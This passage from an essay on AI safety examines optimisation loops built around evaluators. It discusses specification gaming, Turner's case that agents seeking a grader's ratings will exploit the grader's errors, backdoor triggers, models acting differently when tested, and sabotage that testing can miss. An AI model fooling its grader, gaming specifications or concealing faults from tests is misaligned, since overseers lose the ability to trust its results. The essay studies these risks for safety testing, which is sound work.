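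Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. "Finish every job within an hour" meets this requirement, but "finish jobs as fast as possible" does not. For a search loop, this means stopping at the first acceptable candidate instead of looking for the best one. This rule is useful but doesn't guarantee mild selection. If the base model meets the specification once in a million attempts, stopping at the first success applies about as much selection pressure as picking the best of 2.7 million attempts.

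At level 9, people don't have to understand the AI system or the proof that it is safe. They only have to trust the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proven property holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

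They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. The second reply is weaker, because people may be unable to audit a model that is accurate enough for an AI system to plan with.

### Knowing the rule without knowing what satisfies it

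People can read an evaluator's scoring rule and still not know its most important consequence, which is the candidate that will win. The rule for cap sets takes a sentence or two to state, but mathematicians don't know the largest cap set in dimension 7. The search is needed because reading the rule doesn't identify the best candidate.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They illustrate it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and did not foresee that this would include his food, even though his request was short and clear.

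Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must minimise visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cupboards. They argue that powerful general models can make such failures worse, but that narrow objectives, rigorous checks and human judgement can direct the same inventiveness towards discovery.

A readable score makes repairs easier. An engineer who finds a cupboard full of dirty plates can add a term for where things belong, run the search again and compare the results. Changing an agent's trained habits is less direct. But repairing the score afterwards is acceptable only if somebody notices the failure and can undo it. A bad sorting function does no harm in a test environment, but a loop that acts directly on a power grid might do damage before anyone can correct the score.

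### Turner's argument against optimising a grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argues that designing an agent to seek high evaluations from a grader makes this problem far worse than it has to be. In one of his illustrations, a mother gets her child to care about working hard. A child who instead cared only about his mother's opinion of his work would have a reason to look for ways to impress her without working.

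In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner (TurnTrout) considers an agent meant to make diamonds. An agent that wants high ratings from a diamond grader benefits from the grader's mistakes, whereas one that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid them. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so Turner thinks almost any grader can be fooled by some plan. He argues that even if human graders spent 5,000 years considering each plan, some sequence of commands would impair their judgement and get an enormous rating.

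Turner objects to searching every possible plan for the highest score, which forces the designer to strengthen the grader against the system's own search. He doesn't object to planning in general. He says he usually considers at most three plans in a planning session, and that a sensible agent would avoid ideas it expects to corrupt its judgement.

One commenter on the post objected that if searching for high-scoring plans works well, other people will build systems that do it, so somebody has to learn how to do it safely. Another pointed out that charitable funders receive proposals written to impress them, and they try to make their evaluation harder to fool rather than concluding that evaluation is hopeless. TurnTrout replied that funders have no choice, since they live among people with aims of their own, but that a designer starting from scratch shouldn't add an opponent to the system.

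Defenders of oversight by evaluation also argue that training an agent to pursue the intended goal directly can give it a slightly wrong one. If its trainers accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may learn pictures as its goal, and it will then pursue them as hard as an agent graded by an evaluator pursues high ratings. Both designs therefore optimize hard for something that people specified imperfectly, and the choice between them depends on which error is larger. A grader only has to be good enough that the agent it grades can't find its mistakes.

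This last reply is persuasive for a weak search but much less so for a strong one, which fits the experiments on overoptimisation. A plain search loop also lacks the protection Turner expects from a sensible agent, because its script keeps the highest-scoring candidate even if that candidate exploits an error in the evaluator.

However, the base model in a loop may not be trying to fool its evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit an AI helper if the helper directly supplies its training signal, or if the system understands its own situation. The risk also grows with the system's ability and computing power. FunSearch's model saw two earlier functions and completed a third, so it had little opportunity to study its evaluator. The agent in AVO could run the evaluator as often as it liked and investigate why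 an attempt had failed, so it is closer to the kind of agent Turner worries about.

### Two programs that people had to read

Search loops that evolve code produce programs that people can read, unlike neural networks. This was one reason Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling function over a deep-learning policy. The function depends on only two quantities, the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use, so Novikov and colleagues could plot its score for every combination in one figure.

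An engineer can also work out consequences that aren't obvious. When both shares equal c, the score is −(2c + 2), which rises as c falls. So among machines where a job's two shares are equal, the function gives the highest score to the one with the most room. This is the opposite of best fit, the standard packing rule, and an engineer would want to know it before changing the scheduler.

Even this function could mislead a hurried reader, because the code calls the two shares "residuals", which normally means what is left over, when they measure what the job would use. Reading the formula also doesn't show why it saves capacity on Google's workloads. The evidence that it does comes from the simulator and measurements across the fleet.

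The mathematician Geordie Williamson had a harder time with a program that AlphaEvolve found for him and his colleagues. They were studying a network in which each point is one order of n objects, and a line joins two orders if swapping two objects turns one into the other. They wanted to find the largest hypercube (a square or cube extended to more dimensions) in this network. Four objects have 24 orders, 16 of which form a four-dimensional hypercube.

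*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes an evaluator that averaged the size of the hypercube over values of n from 10 to 50. FunSearch found larger hypercubes than the mathematicians expected, and overnight AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better. The program seemed to work for every n, but the mathematicians didn't understand why, so they spent several days working out what it was doing, which Williamson calls "decompiling" it. The result was a natural construction whose dimension grows like n log n, within a constant factor of the best possible.

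Simplicity is only part of the difference. The evaluator had tested sizes up to 50, and the mathematicians wanted a statement about all sizes, so they had to understand the program. The scheduler also has to handle workloads that nobody has tested. But nobody needs to understand the optimiser that found the 48-multiplication method, because anyone can check the method itself. That optimiser includes a step labelled "hallucination loss", which randomly replaces some of the numbers in the method it is adjusting, to encourage exploration according to the comment in the code. Readers can see what the step does, but they would need an ablation to tell whether it helped.

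Williamson makes a related point about proof, which mathematicians have treated for centuries as a measure of understanding because the two usually came together. For about 50 years, computers have made it possible to have proof without understanding, starting with the four-colour theorem, whose proof included a check of thousands of cases. A later proof, of a result about Pythagorean triples, takes up 200 terabytes. Williamson expects AI systems to produce many more proofs without understanding, and describes this as a case of Goodhart's law. Lean may thus be an exact evaluator of whether a theorem is proved and still be a poor proxy for what mathematicians want. Dalrymple and colleagues can accept this limitation for safety, where knowing that a property holds may be enough.

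### Tendencies that come from the model

An evaluator selects among candidates that the base model proposes, and the model may have tendencies that the score doesn't measure. Suppose the model leaves a security hole in one program in 1,000, and the hole doesn't affect the score. The winner then has a hole about one time in 1,000, however long the search runs. But if leaving out a security check makes a program faster, a loop that rewards speed will favour programs without the check. About ten of 10,000 candidates would lack it, and one of them could easily win. If the loop builds on its winners, later programs will probably inherit the fault.

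Testing may not expose a deliberate fault. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could hide a cryptographically hard-to-detect trigger in a model, and that a model might recognise a test and behave differently. An evolved program could contain a similar trigger, and held-out tests wouldn't reveal it if they resembled the visible ones.

Two proposals go well beyond a single readable score. Dalrymple and colleagues would verify the result regardless of where it came from, which works only if the specification covers the harm. Drexler would add critics that differ from the proposing model, but they don't help if they share its blind spots.

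### Where the agency lies

Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out a good response to the problem in front of it, as a chess program does when it searches ahead. An amortised optimiser uses a function, learned from many solved problems, that goes straight from a problem to an answer, much as an experienced player sees a good move at once.

A language model that writes a sorting function from a prompt mostly uses amortised optimisation, because most of the work happened during training. The loop around it optimises directly against the score its user wrote. The model's mistakes usually resemble things in its training data, while direct optimisation can find a strange candidate that scores well. A loop's early candidates are close to what the model usually writes, but later ones can move away from that as the loop feeds high-scoring candidates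 back into the prompt.

Models trained to reason, such as o3, blur the distinction because they can run small searches while producing an answer, using their own tests. The user's evaluator is then only one of the standards that shape the result.

One way to tell which part of a system directs it is to ask what would change if that part were replaced. FunSearch's results were not very sensitive to the choice of model, but a new evaluator turned a search for cap sets into a search for bin-packing rules. Its direction therefore came mainly from the evaluator, and so from the person who wrote it. In AVO, the model also decides what to read, what to try and when to test, so a different model could lead the search to different solutions. The evaluator still sets the overall direction, but it accounts for less of what the system does along the way.

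Novikov and colleagues write that in AlphaEvolve the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". People often care about the how as well, as physicists did when a controller put heavy strain on their fusion reactor. When a model invents the tasks and writes their code, as in OMNI-EPIC, the target isn't a person's statement of what they want. People could still read each task, but the loop may produce tasks faster than anyone can review them.

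The person who wrote the evaluator and started the search is responsible for it, even if they didn't intend the result. Leaving out an obvious safety requirement is careless, but writing a careful specification that fails in a way experts also missed is a different kind of mistake.

### What this means for testing models

Developers and outside testers often test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such tests can miss serious problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

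A model that passes a safety test on its own may still be dangerous in a search loop. Suppose a model produces a working attack on a computer system once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 100 attempts has only a 1% chance of finding one. A loop that makes 10,000 attempts and tests each against a copy of the target has a 63% chance. If the loop can also reward partial progress, it may need far fewer attempts.

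The difference should be largest where a computer can check the harmful result. A script can check whether a program breaks into a test server, but not whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous pathogen work. Testers could therefore start with the dangerous abilities that have accurate, easy-to-run evaluators, and report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts and the kind of feedback.

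As with exploits of a score, testers need to check the winners as well as the average candidate for harmful tendencies. If 1,000 answers from a model contain no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. At that rate, a loop that generates 100,000 candidates might produce 300 sabotaged ones.

A scaffold can also make a model safer by rejecting its bad answers or keeping it in an isolated environment. But a developer who tests one well-guarded loop has not tested the others that users might build, some of which take only a short script. Tests with a strong loop give a better estimate of what a model could do when other people use it, but the estimate is still a lower limit because somebody may later write a better evaluator.
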